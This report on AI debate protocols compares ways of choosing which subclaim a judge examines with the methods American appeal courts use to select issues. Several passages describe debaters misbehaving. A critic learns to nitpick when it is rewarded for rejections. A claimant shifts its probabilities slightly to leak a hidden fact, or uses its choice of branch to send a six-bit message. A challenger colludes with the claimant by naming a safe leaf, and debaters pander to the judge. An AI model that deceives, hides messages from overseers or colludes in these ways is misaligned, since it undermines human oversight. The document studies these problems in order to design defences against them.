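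Telling the critic to be fair made no lasting difference. One prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws. But the critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, so it learned the same nitpicking style as a critic with an openly hostile prompt. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict. The critic learned slowly, possibly because the judge was hard to persuade or inconsistent.

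Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very troubled by a dishonest critic, because developers would discard it and deploy only the solver. The critic can argue like a zealous defence lawyer as long as the solver learns to give correct answers. They worry more that the limits needed to contain the critic may also suppress good objections.

Critics can also lose a judge's trust by accident. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments, the critics had no private space to think, so they often raised and withdrew several supposed flaws before reaching a real one. By then, the judge had reason to doubt everything they said.

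### From verdicts to branches

In all of these experiments, the judge decided whether a whole answer was right and never had to choose a subclaim, so any conclusions about that choice are inferences.

Picking the false branch takes the same kind of ability as recognising a wrong solution. A critic that is better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions will therefore probably be better at picking the branch too, and the judge can only make the result worse by overruling it. Suppose an honest challenger identifies the false branch 90% of the time at each level. If the challenger chooses, it reaches the false leaf in 73% of three-level debates. Now suppose the judge chooses after hearing both sides, and the lying claimant persuades it to reject the challenger's correct suggestion 30% of the time. The success rate falls to 63% at each level and 25% over three levels.

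A mistaken verdict can also be easier to repair than a mistaken branch. Kenton and colleagues asked the judge for eight separate verdicts on each answer and averaged them, but a debate can't go back once it has moved to a true branch. Taking eight votes on which branch to follow would reduce the effect of careless errors, but not of a bias that all eight votes share.

If a judge summarises the debate by repeating whatever the more forceful party said, letting the judge choose the branch in effect lets that party choose. The designer would then face the drawbacks of letting a party choose, without knowing which party it was.

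A challenger needs many words to explain an error but only two bits to name one of four branches. The evidence on long criticisms suggests that a protocol could have the challenger only name a branch at each intermediate level and save its arguments for the leaf. The challenger would then have no opportunity to persuade the judge at the intermediate levels, which would remove most of the reason for giving the judge a say there.

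The judge may still choose better than the challenger in some debates, for instance because training has taught the challenger to attack whatever sounds worst. Arguments with a known flaw can test the judge, just as they can show whether a challenger is guessing. The judge would first choose a branch after seeing only the subclaims. Then, on a fresh set of arguments, it would choose after hearing a claimant trained to hide the flaw. If the judge chooses well from the subclaims alone but poorly after hearing the claimant, it should choose before the parties speak.

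### What honest parties can still convey

Letting a party choose can mislead the judge even when the party's claim is true. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue study a party that deserves to win but has a second aim. In their example, the claimant correctly argues that a bridge is unsafe, but also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can prove its case while favouring evidence that points to maintenance. Every statement is accurate and the verdict is correct, but the judge also forms an opinion about the cause of the damage, which nobody debated.

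The theorems apply to doubly-efficient debate, in which the claimant states a probability at each uncertain step. The challenger can't object to very small errors, because honest estimates also vary a little. The claimant can therefore shift every probability slightly up if a hidden fact is true and slightly down if it is false.

With the smallest value of the constant K, the proof allows shifts of up to about 1/2,400, or 0.04 percentage points, which can't move the claimant's chance of winning by more than about 1.3 percentage points. If there are 5.76 million steps, each with a true probability of 50%, chance alone makes the number of recorded yeses vary by about 1,200 either way. The shifts add or remove about 2,400, so someone who knew what to look for could count the yeses and infer the hidden fact correctly about 98% of the time.

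The amount of information conveyed grows with the square of the shift, so with half the shift, it would take four times as many steps to reach the same amount.

As a partial remedy, Holland, Zhu and Xue propose letting the challenger also object to a run of estimates that lean the same way. A deliberate shift doesn't cancel out over many rounds the way random errors tend to. By their formula, catching shifts of 1/2,400 takes a window of 256 rounds. An honest claimant still wins at least 60% of the time under this rule, while one that shifts its estimates by that much wins less than 1%. However, the judge must check the whole window instead of one step, and smaller shifts can still go unnoticed.

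Another of their examples is closer to choosing a branch. A program searches a list for any marked entry, and every marked entry is a correct answer. Three-quarters of the marked entries are in one half of the list. If the program searches at random, the half where it finds its answer is evidence about which half has more marked entries. If the program can choose where to look first, it can use that choice to send a message and still give a correct answer.

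A claimant who chooses the path of a debate has the same freedom. In the 64-leaf tree, an honest claimant would win at any leaf, so it could use its choice of leaf to send a six-bit message to someone who reads the transcript, using a code they agreed on in advance. It could also choose the true branch that gives the judge the impression most useful to the claimant. An honest challenger facing a single false leaf lacks this freedom because it must go to that leaf to win.

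This is a real but limited argument for taking the choice away from a party that would win on many branches. Holland, Zhu and Xue don't compare selection rules, and the leak in their theorems comes from the stated probabilities, which would be the same whoever picked the branch. The argument also doesn't favour the judge in particular, since a fair random draw closes this channel completely, while a judge who listens to the parties first may let them reopen it. Whoever chooses, the claimant still writes the subclaims, and could divide the question about the bridge into four branches that are all about maintenance.

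## How courts decide which issues are reviewed

A trial can involve hundreds of rulings, and an appeals court usually reviews only a few of them. In most American appeals, the losing party picks them. The U.S. Supreme Court picks its own cases, and some agencies that pay benefits check a share of their awards at random. These rules have been in use long enough for their weaknesses to show. The cases and articles on appeals don't discuss AI debate, so all comparisons with it are inferences.

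### The losing side picks the issues

American courts follow a principle called party presentation, under which the parties decide what to argue about and the court rules only on that. The leading recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Sineneng-Smith* (2020). Evelyn Sineneng-Smith, an immigration consultant, charged clients for applications she knew came too late to help them. A jury convicted her under a law against encouraging people to stay in the country illegally. On appeal, she argued that the law didn't cover her conduct and that, if it did, it violated her own constitutional rights.

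The appeal judges preferred a different argument. They invited three outside organisations to address whether the law was invalid because it could punish other people's speech, such as a grandmother urging her grandchild to stay in the country. At the new hearing, the organisations got 20 minutes and Sineneng-Smith's lawyer got 10. The judges then struck down the law on that ground. The Supreme Court unanimously set their decision aside and told them to decide the case the parties had brought.

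The Court has since enforced the principle against another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit. In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), the prisoner argued only that his lawyer should have asked for the other jurors to be questioned after one juror visited the crime scene on his own. The Fourth Circuit ordered a new trial because of combined failures by the juror, the judge and the lawyer, a claim the prisoner had never made.

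The Supreme Court's *Order List* of 26 May 2026 contains a similar reversal. An association of immigration judges had challenged a rule about public speeches. Both sides accepted that Congress had sent certain workplace complaints to an administrative board and disagreed only about whether this complaint was one of them. The Fourth Circuit decided that it was, but sent the case back to find out whether the board still worked as Congress had intended.

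In both reversals, the Supreme Court objected that the Fourth Circuit had given the parties no chance to respond to its theory. A debate protocol that lets the judge examine a branch neither debater has disputed should therefore give both debaters a turn to address that branch.

The Court calls party presentation "supple, not ironclad". Judges may help people who represent themselves and correct an obvious mistake in counting the days to a deadline. A party that fails to object at trial normally forfeits the point, but in federal criminal cases an appeal court may still correct a plain error. The error must be obvious, have affected the defendant's substantial rights, and seriously harm the fairness, integrity or public reputation of the proceedings.

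Forfeiture makes parties object early, while the trial judge can still fix the mistake. A debate could use the same rule against the critic that agreed with a solution until its final turn and then attacked it. The debate judge would ignore any objection that the critic could have raised while the claimant could still answer.

A plain-error exception would also help, because judges in the OpenAI trials could treat a claim as true if both debaters accepted it. The exception would let the judge reject an obviously false subclaim even if the challenger had missed it. It would have to stay narrow, because a judge who used it for every doubtful subclaim would in effect be choosing the branch.

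### Choosing among several errors

A losing party with several possible complaints has to decide which to raise. In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), the Supreme Court considered whether the client or the lawyer makes that decision. A New York jury had convicted David Barnes of robbery and assault, and he wanted his court-appointed lawyer to raise several points on appeal. The lawyer rejected most of them, listed seven points he was considering, and argued three. The Court held that the Constitution doesn't require an appointed lawyer to raise every arguable point the client wants.

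The Court's main reason was that weak points damage strong ones. It quoted Justice Robert Jackson's remark that legal contentions, "like the currency, depreciate through over-issue". It also cited a warning in a manual for lawyers in the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, that a brief covering more than three or four matters may suggest that none of them is serious.

A rough calculation shows how adding a weak complaint can hurt an appeal. Suppose a lawyer has three complaints, each with an independent 20% chance of winning the appeal. Together they give the lawyer a 49% chance of winning. A fourth complaint with a 5% chance would raise this to 51% if it had no other effect. But if it made the judges more sceptical and lowered the other three to 17% each, the overall chance would fall to 46%.

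A weak objection does more harm to the debater who raises it in recursive debate than to a party in an appeal, because an appeal court can rule on every complaint and a single good one may be enough to win. Under the OpenAI rules, a dishonest debater who chose the next dispute could pick the honest debater's only mistake.

A designer could instead copy the courts and follow two or three disputed branches. If every subclaim must be true, the claimant would lose when any of those branches ended at a false leaf. An honest challenger could then raise an uncertain objection more safely, but the judge would have more work, and a dishonest challenger would have more chances to win through a judge's mistake.

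Not all the justices agreed that the lawyer should decide. Justice Blackmun accepted the result but thought that lawyers have an ethical duty to raise any arguable point on which the client insists, and two other justices dissented. The question is hard partly because the client, who is the one who goes to prison, has less expertise than the lawyer. A challenger in a debate has no client, so a designer can decide who chooses the subclaim based on accuracy alone.

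### When losers appeal only real errors

Letting the loser choose saves work only if losers mostly appeal wrong decisions. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argued that appeals let society use what the parties know about mistakes. A loser has little to gain from paying for an appeal if they know the court was right, and more if they know it was wrong. The appeal court then considers only a fraction of all cases, which may be cheaper than making every trial more accurate.

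Shavell stated the conditions exactly in *Reply to a Comment* (1996). Let R_c be what a loser expects to gain from an appeal if the court made an error, R_n the expected gain if it didn't, and c the cost of appealing. Losers appeal real errors and nothing else if

R_c > c > R_n

A fee can restore the condition if appeals are too cheap, and a subsidy can if they are too expensive. Suppose $100,000 is at stake, and an appeal succeeds 80% of the time after a real error and 10% of the time otherwise. The expected return from an appeal is then $80,000 after a real error (R_c) and $10,000 otherwise (R_n).

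| Cost of appealing | Who appeals | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | Every loser | A fee between $5,000 and $75,000 |
| $30,000 | Only losers with a real error | Nothing needed |
| $90,000 | Nobody | A subsidy between $10,000 and $80,000 |

A single fee works badly when the stakes vary. Suppose the fee is $30,000, and an appeal has a 10% chance of overturning a correct decision and an 80% chance of overturning a wrong one. Someone with $1 million at stake would appeal a correct decision, because the chance of winning is worth $100,000. Someone with $20,000 at stake would accept a wrong decision, because the chance of winning is worth only $16,000.

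A debate designer has an advantage here, because the designer can set the same stakes for every debate. Suppose a successful objection earns 10 points, and judges uphold 90% of correct objections and 20% of false ones. If the designer deducts between 2 and 9 points for every objection made, debaters will gain on average from correct objections and lose on average from false ones. The designer has to measure those two percentages first, and they may change as the debaters learn to persuade the judge.

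The condition also assumes that the loser knows whether there was an error and can show the appeal court where it is. In an obfuscated argument, an honest challenger's objections succeed hardly more often than a liar's, so R_c is close to R_n and no charge can separate honest challengers from liars.

Edward Schwartz raised a different objection in *A Comment on "The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction"* (1995). If losers appeal only when the court has made an error, then any appeal proves that there was an error, and a judge who realises this can reverse the decision without studying it. Once judges do that, every loser has a reason to appeal, and the system no longer separates good appeals from bad.

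Shavell answered that the rules should forbid judges to infer error from the existence of an appeal. He had asked several teachers of civil procedure, who agreed that it would look unseemly for a judge to cite the existence of an appeal as a reason for reversing, and that doing so might itself be an error. Schwartz had already rejected this answer, arguing that a rational judge wouldn't ignore useful evidence just because a rule required it.

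The same thing can happen in a debate. If the challenger objects only when it is right, the judge may start to believe every objection, and the challenger then learns to object to everything. Courts can't hide an appeal from the judge, but a debate designer could hide whether an objection is sincere by mixing in leaves that the challenger believes are true and instructing it to argue against those too. The judge would then have to examine the leaf itself, although this would take extra judgments and train the challenger to argue for things it doesn't believe.

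### Mistakes that the threat of appeal prevents

The right to appeal can also improve decisions that nobody appeals. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, describes a judge who has their own preferences but wants to avoid an appeal. Suppose the correct award in a case is $50,000 and an appeal costs each side $5,000. A judge who would like to award $80,000 awards $55,000 instead, because the party that has to pay would appeal anything higher. In this simple model, the right to appeal reduces the error from $30,000 to $5,000 without any appeal taking place.

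The remaining error is as large as the cost of appealing. With several levels of appeal, the first decision can be wrong by as much as the total cost of appealing at every level. Shavell shows that a full subsidy would remove this error in the simple model. When judges can't predict who will appeal, some appeals do take place, and a subsidy may then cost more than it is worth.

In a recursive debate, exposing a lie takes more effort with each level the challenger has to work through. A claimant could therefore get away with lies too small to be worth pursuing, and the deeper the debate, the larger those lies could be. Requiring less effort from challengers reduces the size of lie that can go unchallenged, but it also makes pointless objections easier to raise.

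Under Shavell's model, it is also hard to tell why a challenger stops objecting during training. The claimant may have stopped lying because it expects to be caught, or the challenger may have become too weak to notice the lies. Testing the challenger on arguments with a known flaw would show which has happened.

### Fees and penalties

Losing parties in the United States file hundreds of thousands of appeals a year, and about three-quarters fail, according to Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*. One reason they appeal so often despite these odds is that an appellant doesn't pay the other side's costs or the court's.

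In Shavell's example, an appeal costs $100,000 in total, of which the appellant pays $40,000, and a reversal is worth $250,000. The appellant gains on average from any appeal with more than a 16% chance of success, but when everyone's costs are counted, an appeal is worthwhile only if the chance is above 40%. A $60,000 fee would raise the appellant's threshold to 40%.

Real fees are much lower. In *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025), the Supreme Court ordered the prisoner to pay $300 in costs after he lost. Courts can't raise fees freely, because access to an appeal is partly a matter of right. A state that offers appeals to people who can pay must also provide them for people who can't (*Jones v. Barnes*). Shavell also doubts that the authorities have enough information to set accurate fees.

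Penalties for hopeless appeals are more selective, because a court imposes them after it has seen the case. According to Advocate Magazine's *10 good reasons not to appeal*, a California court may penalise a client who appeals to harass the other side or cause delay. It may also penalise a lawyer if any reasonable lawyer would agree that the appeal is completely without merit. This strict standard spares most people who appeal in good faith and lose, but it also leaves many weak appeals unpunished.

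The recursion payments in the OpenAI rules are like a fee, since a debater is charged for choosing a branch, right or wrong. A designer could replace them with a penalty for an objection that fails at the leaf. An honest challenger would then lose nothing by following a flaw through six levels, as long as it found the flaw. But this penalty would not deter looping, because a debate that loops never reaches a leaf.

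Shavell also proposes saving effort by letting appellants ask for a short preliminary review. Suppose this review costs $20,000 in total and everyone learns from it whether the chance of reversal is 10% or 90%. If the appellant starts with a 50% chance, going straight to a full appeal yields an average net benefit of $25,000. Having the short review first, and dropping the appeal if the chance turns out to be 10%, yields $42,500.

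| Appellant's initial chance of reversal | Best course in Shavell's example |
|---|---|
| Below 23% | Don't appeal |
| 23% to 69% | Ask for the short review first |
| Above 69% | Go straight to a full appeal |

Only the appellant knows which row applies, so Shavell would let the appellant choose between the two options. He found no legal system that offers both at the same stage.

A debate could let an unsure challenger ask for the judge's first impression of a branch before committing to it. Shavell assumes that an appeal court's short review is informative, partly because the court is predicting its own ruling. A debate judge can also predict its own ruling near the leaves, where it will soon have to decide the same point. Higher up, the judge would be guessing about a large subclaim that it can't check, so its first impression would be much less informative.

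### How the Supreme Court chooses its cases

Since 1925, the Supreme Court has been almost entirely free to choose its cases. The losing party files a petition for certiorari, which asks the Court to review the decision. *Reviewing fast or slow* (Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni, 2025) reports that the Court now hears fewer than 70 cases a term out of thousands of petitions. Four of the nine justices can accept a case, but deciding it takes a majority.

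In the *Order List* of 26 May 2026, the Court refused 54 petitions and accepted one, the immigration judges' case, which it decided the same day. It refused 50 of them in a single eight-word sentence and added only short notes for the other four, such as that one justice would have taken the case. A refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place without approving its reasoning. Similarly, a branch that a debate leaves unexamined hasn't passed any test.

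The Court can also narrow a case by accepting only some of the questions in a petition. It may rewrite a question, and it sometimes asks for further argument on a point that the parties neglected. The opinion in *Sineneng-Smith* lists examples from 2015 to 2020. In one, the Court asked whether it could settle the case without striking down the disputed regulations. In rare cases, it asked about a constitutional issue that the accepted question involved but didn't directly raise.

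The Court saw no resemblance between these requests and what the appeal judges had done to Sineneng-Smith, whose own lawyer had only a secondary role in the second hearing. A debate judge's power could be limited in a similar way. The judge could choose among the branches the debaters dispute, or ask them to make a disputed subclaim more precise, but the debaters would still do the arguing.

Supreme Court justices have thousands of petitions to sort, so they look for quick signs that a case matters, and lawyers know this. *Strategic Auditing in a Political Hierarchy* (Cameron, Segal and Songer, 2000) describes 1984 research on one such sign, a conflict between the lower court's decision and an earlier Supreme Court ruling. More than half of all petitions claimed a conflict, and more than a tenth claimed six or more. When the researcher separated real conflicts from exaggerated ones, a real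 conflict was the best single predictor that the Court would take the case.

The sign remained useful despite exaggerated claims because somebody could still check them with reasonable effort. A debate judge who picks branches by how strongly the challenger objects has no such check, so every objection will soon sound equally strong.

### Auditing decisions that look suspicious

Cameron and colleagues model the Supreme Court as an auditor that can't check everything. In their example, a lower court decides whether to admit evidence from a police search. It knows all the facts, including those found only by reading the testimony carefully. The higher court sees the lower court's decision and the basic facts, such as whether the police searched a car or a home. It can let the decision stand or conduct a full review, which takes effort but reveals the remaining facts.

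Suppose the higher court is conservative and admits evidence more readily than the lower court does. If the more liberal lower court still admits the evidence, the higher court would have admitted it too, so it has no need to review the decision. If the lower court excludes the evidence, it may have had a good reason or it may have followed its own preferences. The higher court reviews some of these exclusions, and how often it does so depends on the basic facts and on how liberal the lower court is.

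In doubtful cases, the higher court has to choose at random which decisions to review. If it reviewed every suspicious decision, the lower court would stop breaking the rules and the reviews would be wasted, but if it reviewed none, the lower court could break the rules freely. Random review keeps the lower court cautious, though it lets a few wrong decisions stand.

Cameron and colleagues tested the model on a random sample of 274 search-and-seizure decisions that losing parties took to the Supreme Court between 1972 and 1986, and the results broadly supported it. However, Lax (2003), in *Certiorari and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy*, uses another model to show that even a higher court that can freely choose its cases has only a limited ability to make lower courts comply.

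The weighted draw in FBS debate follows the same logic when it leaves out the 33 papers that the claimant counts against itself. This works because the claimant's aim is known. A claimant with a hidden second aim, like the one that wanted to blame poor maintenance for the unsafe bridge, could lie on a point that the draw leaves out.

Hirsch and colleagues add summary reversal to this kind of model, which takes less work than a full review. The Supreme Court can reverse a decision this way without full written arguments or a hearing, as it did in both of the Fourth Circuit cases. In their model, the higher court doesn't know whether the lower court shares its views, and it can reverse a suspicious decision without learning the remaining facts.

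This threat makes disobedient lower courts obey more often, but it also makes loyal ones afraid of reversal. Suppose the facts of an unusual case call for excluding the evidence, and the higher court would agree if it knew them. A loyal lower court may still admit the evidence, because the higher court expects that ruling and might quickly reverse an exclusion. Hirsch and colleagues call this pandering.

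The higher court can end up worse off with summary reversal than without it. It would do better to promise not to overuse summary reversal, but when a suspicious decision arrives, it has no reason to keep that promise. Harsher consequences for reversal don't reliably help, because they make full reviews a stronger deterrent but also make loyal lower courts more afraid of a mistaken summary reversal.

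If a debate judge rejected surprising subclaims without checking them, an honest claimant would face the same pressure and learn to say what the judge already believes. Unlike a court, a designer can make a promise binding by building it into the software. For example, the protocol could record a loss only after the judge has decided a leaf.

### When nobody has looked for errors

Letting the losing side choose the issues fails when that side has nobody who can find the errors. According to *Jones v. Barnes*, the Supreme Court held in *Anders v. California* (1967) that an appointed lawyer must argue the client's case vigorously and may not abandon an appeal that has an arguable issue. A lawyer who finds no such issue must ask the court for permission to withdraw and file a brief citing anything in the record that might support an appeal. The court then examines the whole record itself. If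 it finds an arguable issue, the client gets a lawyer to argue it.

When a challenger reports no flaw, the judge can't tell whether the challenger searched carefully. A court has the same problem when a lawyer finds nothing to appeal. The court can read everything itself, but a debate judge can't do that when the argument is large. This matters most after training, if developers trust an answer whenever the challenger raises no objection.

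The lawyer's brief is easier to copy in a debate protocol, which could require a challenger with no objection to name the leaf it considers weakest, so that the judge can check it. In tests with a known flaw, a careful challenger should name the false leaf far more often than chance. The check would take only one judgment per debate. However, a dishonest challenger working with the claimant could name a safe leaf.

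### Mistakes that nobody appeals

Some mistakes never reach an appeal court because they harm nobody who could appeal. Shavell gives the example of the U.S. Social Security Administration, where the person claiming a benefit is often the only party. That person may appeal if a claim is wrongly refused, but has no reason to appeal if it is wrongly granted. If the claimant were the only party in the earlier example, the official who wanted to award $80,000 instead of $50,000 could do so without risking an appeal.

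Random checks can catch both kinds of mistake. Shavell compares appeals with a system in which a supervisor checks a fixed share of decisions, corrects any errors and punishes the official responsible. If the punishment is nine times as large as the official's gain from a wrong decision, checking one decision in ten is enough to remove the temptation. But the checks cost just as much when every decision is correct, whereas no one appeals if the threat of appeal deters every error.

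The agency has also tried targeting particular judges for review. The Bellmon Amendment, a 1980 law, required it to review decisions by its administrative law judges even when no claimant appealed. It first focused on judges who granted an unusually large share of claims. The judges' association sued, arguing that this pressured them to deny more claims.

In *Association of Administrative Law Judges v. Heckler* (1984), a federal court in Washington found that the programme had created an atmosphere of tension and unfairness. It issued no order against the agency, which had already changed its methods. The agency's later regulations let it pick cases at random or for features that make an error likely, but not because of who decided them.

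Checking the judges who grant the most claims will probably turn up more wrong awards per case than checking a random sample. But a judge can escape such checks by refusing claims, including valid ones, which is another form of pandering. If 10% of all awards are wrong, a random sample of 400 will include about 40 wrong awards and allow the overall error rate to be estimated to within about three percentage points. A targeted sample of the same size might include 80, but it would give no reliable estimate of the overall rate because it provides little information about the other judges.

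A developer who examined a model more often because it frequently called software safe would create the same pressure, because the model could avoid scrutiny by calling safe programs unsafe. It would be better to choose branches by their content, for example by more often checking claims about how a program handles passwords, and to add a small random sample to measure the error rate.

### Where courts and debates differ

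Courts also choose cases for reasons other than finding mistakes. A reversal can settle a point of law for thousands of people who aren't involved, which is one reason Shavell thinks an appeal can be worth less to the loser than to society. The Supreme Court often takes a case because lower courts disagree, and it sometimes takes one to confirm a decision and make it binding nationwide. Cameron and colleagues note that the Court affirmed about 23% of the search-and-seizure decisions it reviewed in the period they studied. Success rates at the Supreme Court are therefore a poor guide to how well a selection rule finds errors.

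A debate could still make some use of precedent. If the judge has decided that a library function works correctly, later debates about the same version of the library could rely on that ruling. A mistaken ruling would affect every debate that relied on it, so rulings that will be reused deserve more careful checking than others.

Rules on appeals also protect rights, even where that makes verdicts less accurate. American prosecutors ordinarily can't appeal an acquittal, so a wrongful one usually stands. An AI claimant has no such right, so a designer is free to examine more closely whichever answer would do more harm if it were wrong. For example, a claim that a program is safe may deserve many more checks than a claim that it is unsafe.

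Appeal courts generally explain their decisions so that the losing party can see that somebody considered its argument. A litigant would probably object if the court had picked one of its complaints at random. An AI debater is not owed an explanation, which removes one of the main objections to choosing at random. Developers still need a record of how the protocol chose each branch, because without it they can't find out why a false claim got through.

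The two sides in a lawsuit usually have different lawyers, information and amounts of money. Two copies of one model have the same abilities, so neither has an advantage like better lawyers or more money, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. If the claimant makes a false subclaim by mistake, the challenger will probably make the same mistake and not object. The error then stands, just as a wrong benefit award stands because nobody has a reason to appeal it. A random check can find such an error if the judge can decide the final subclaim, so a debate between copies needs some random checks even when the challenger is very good.
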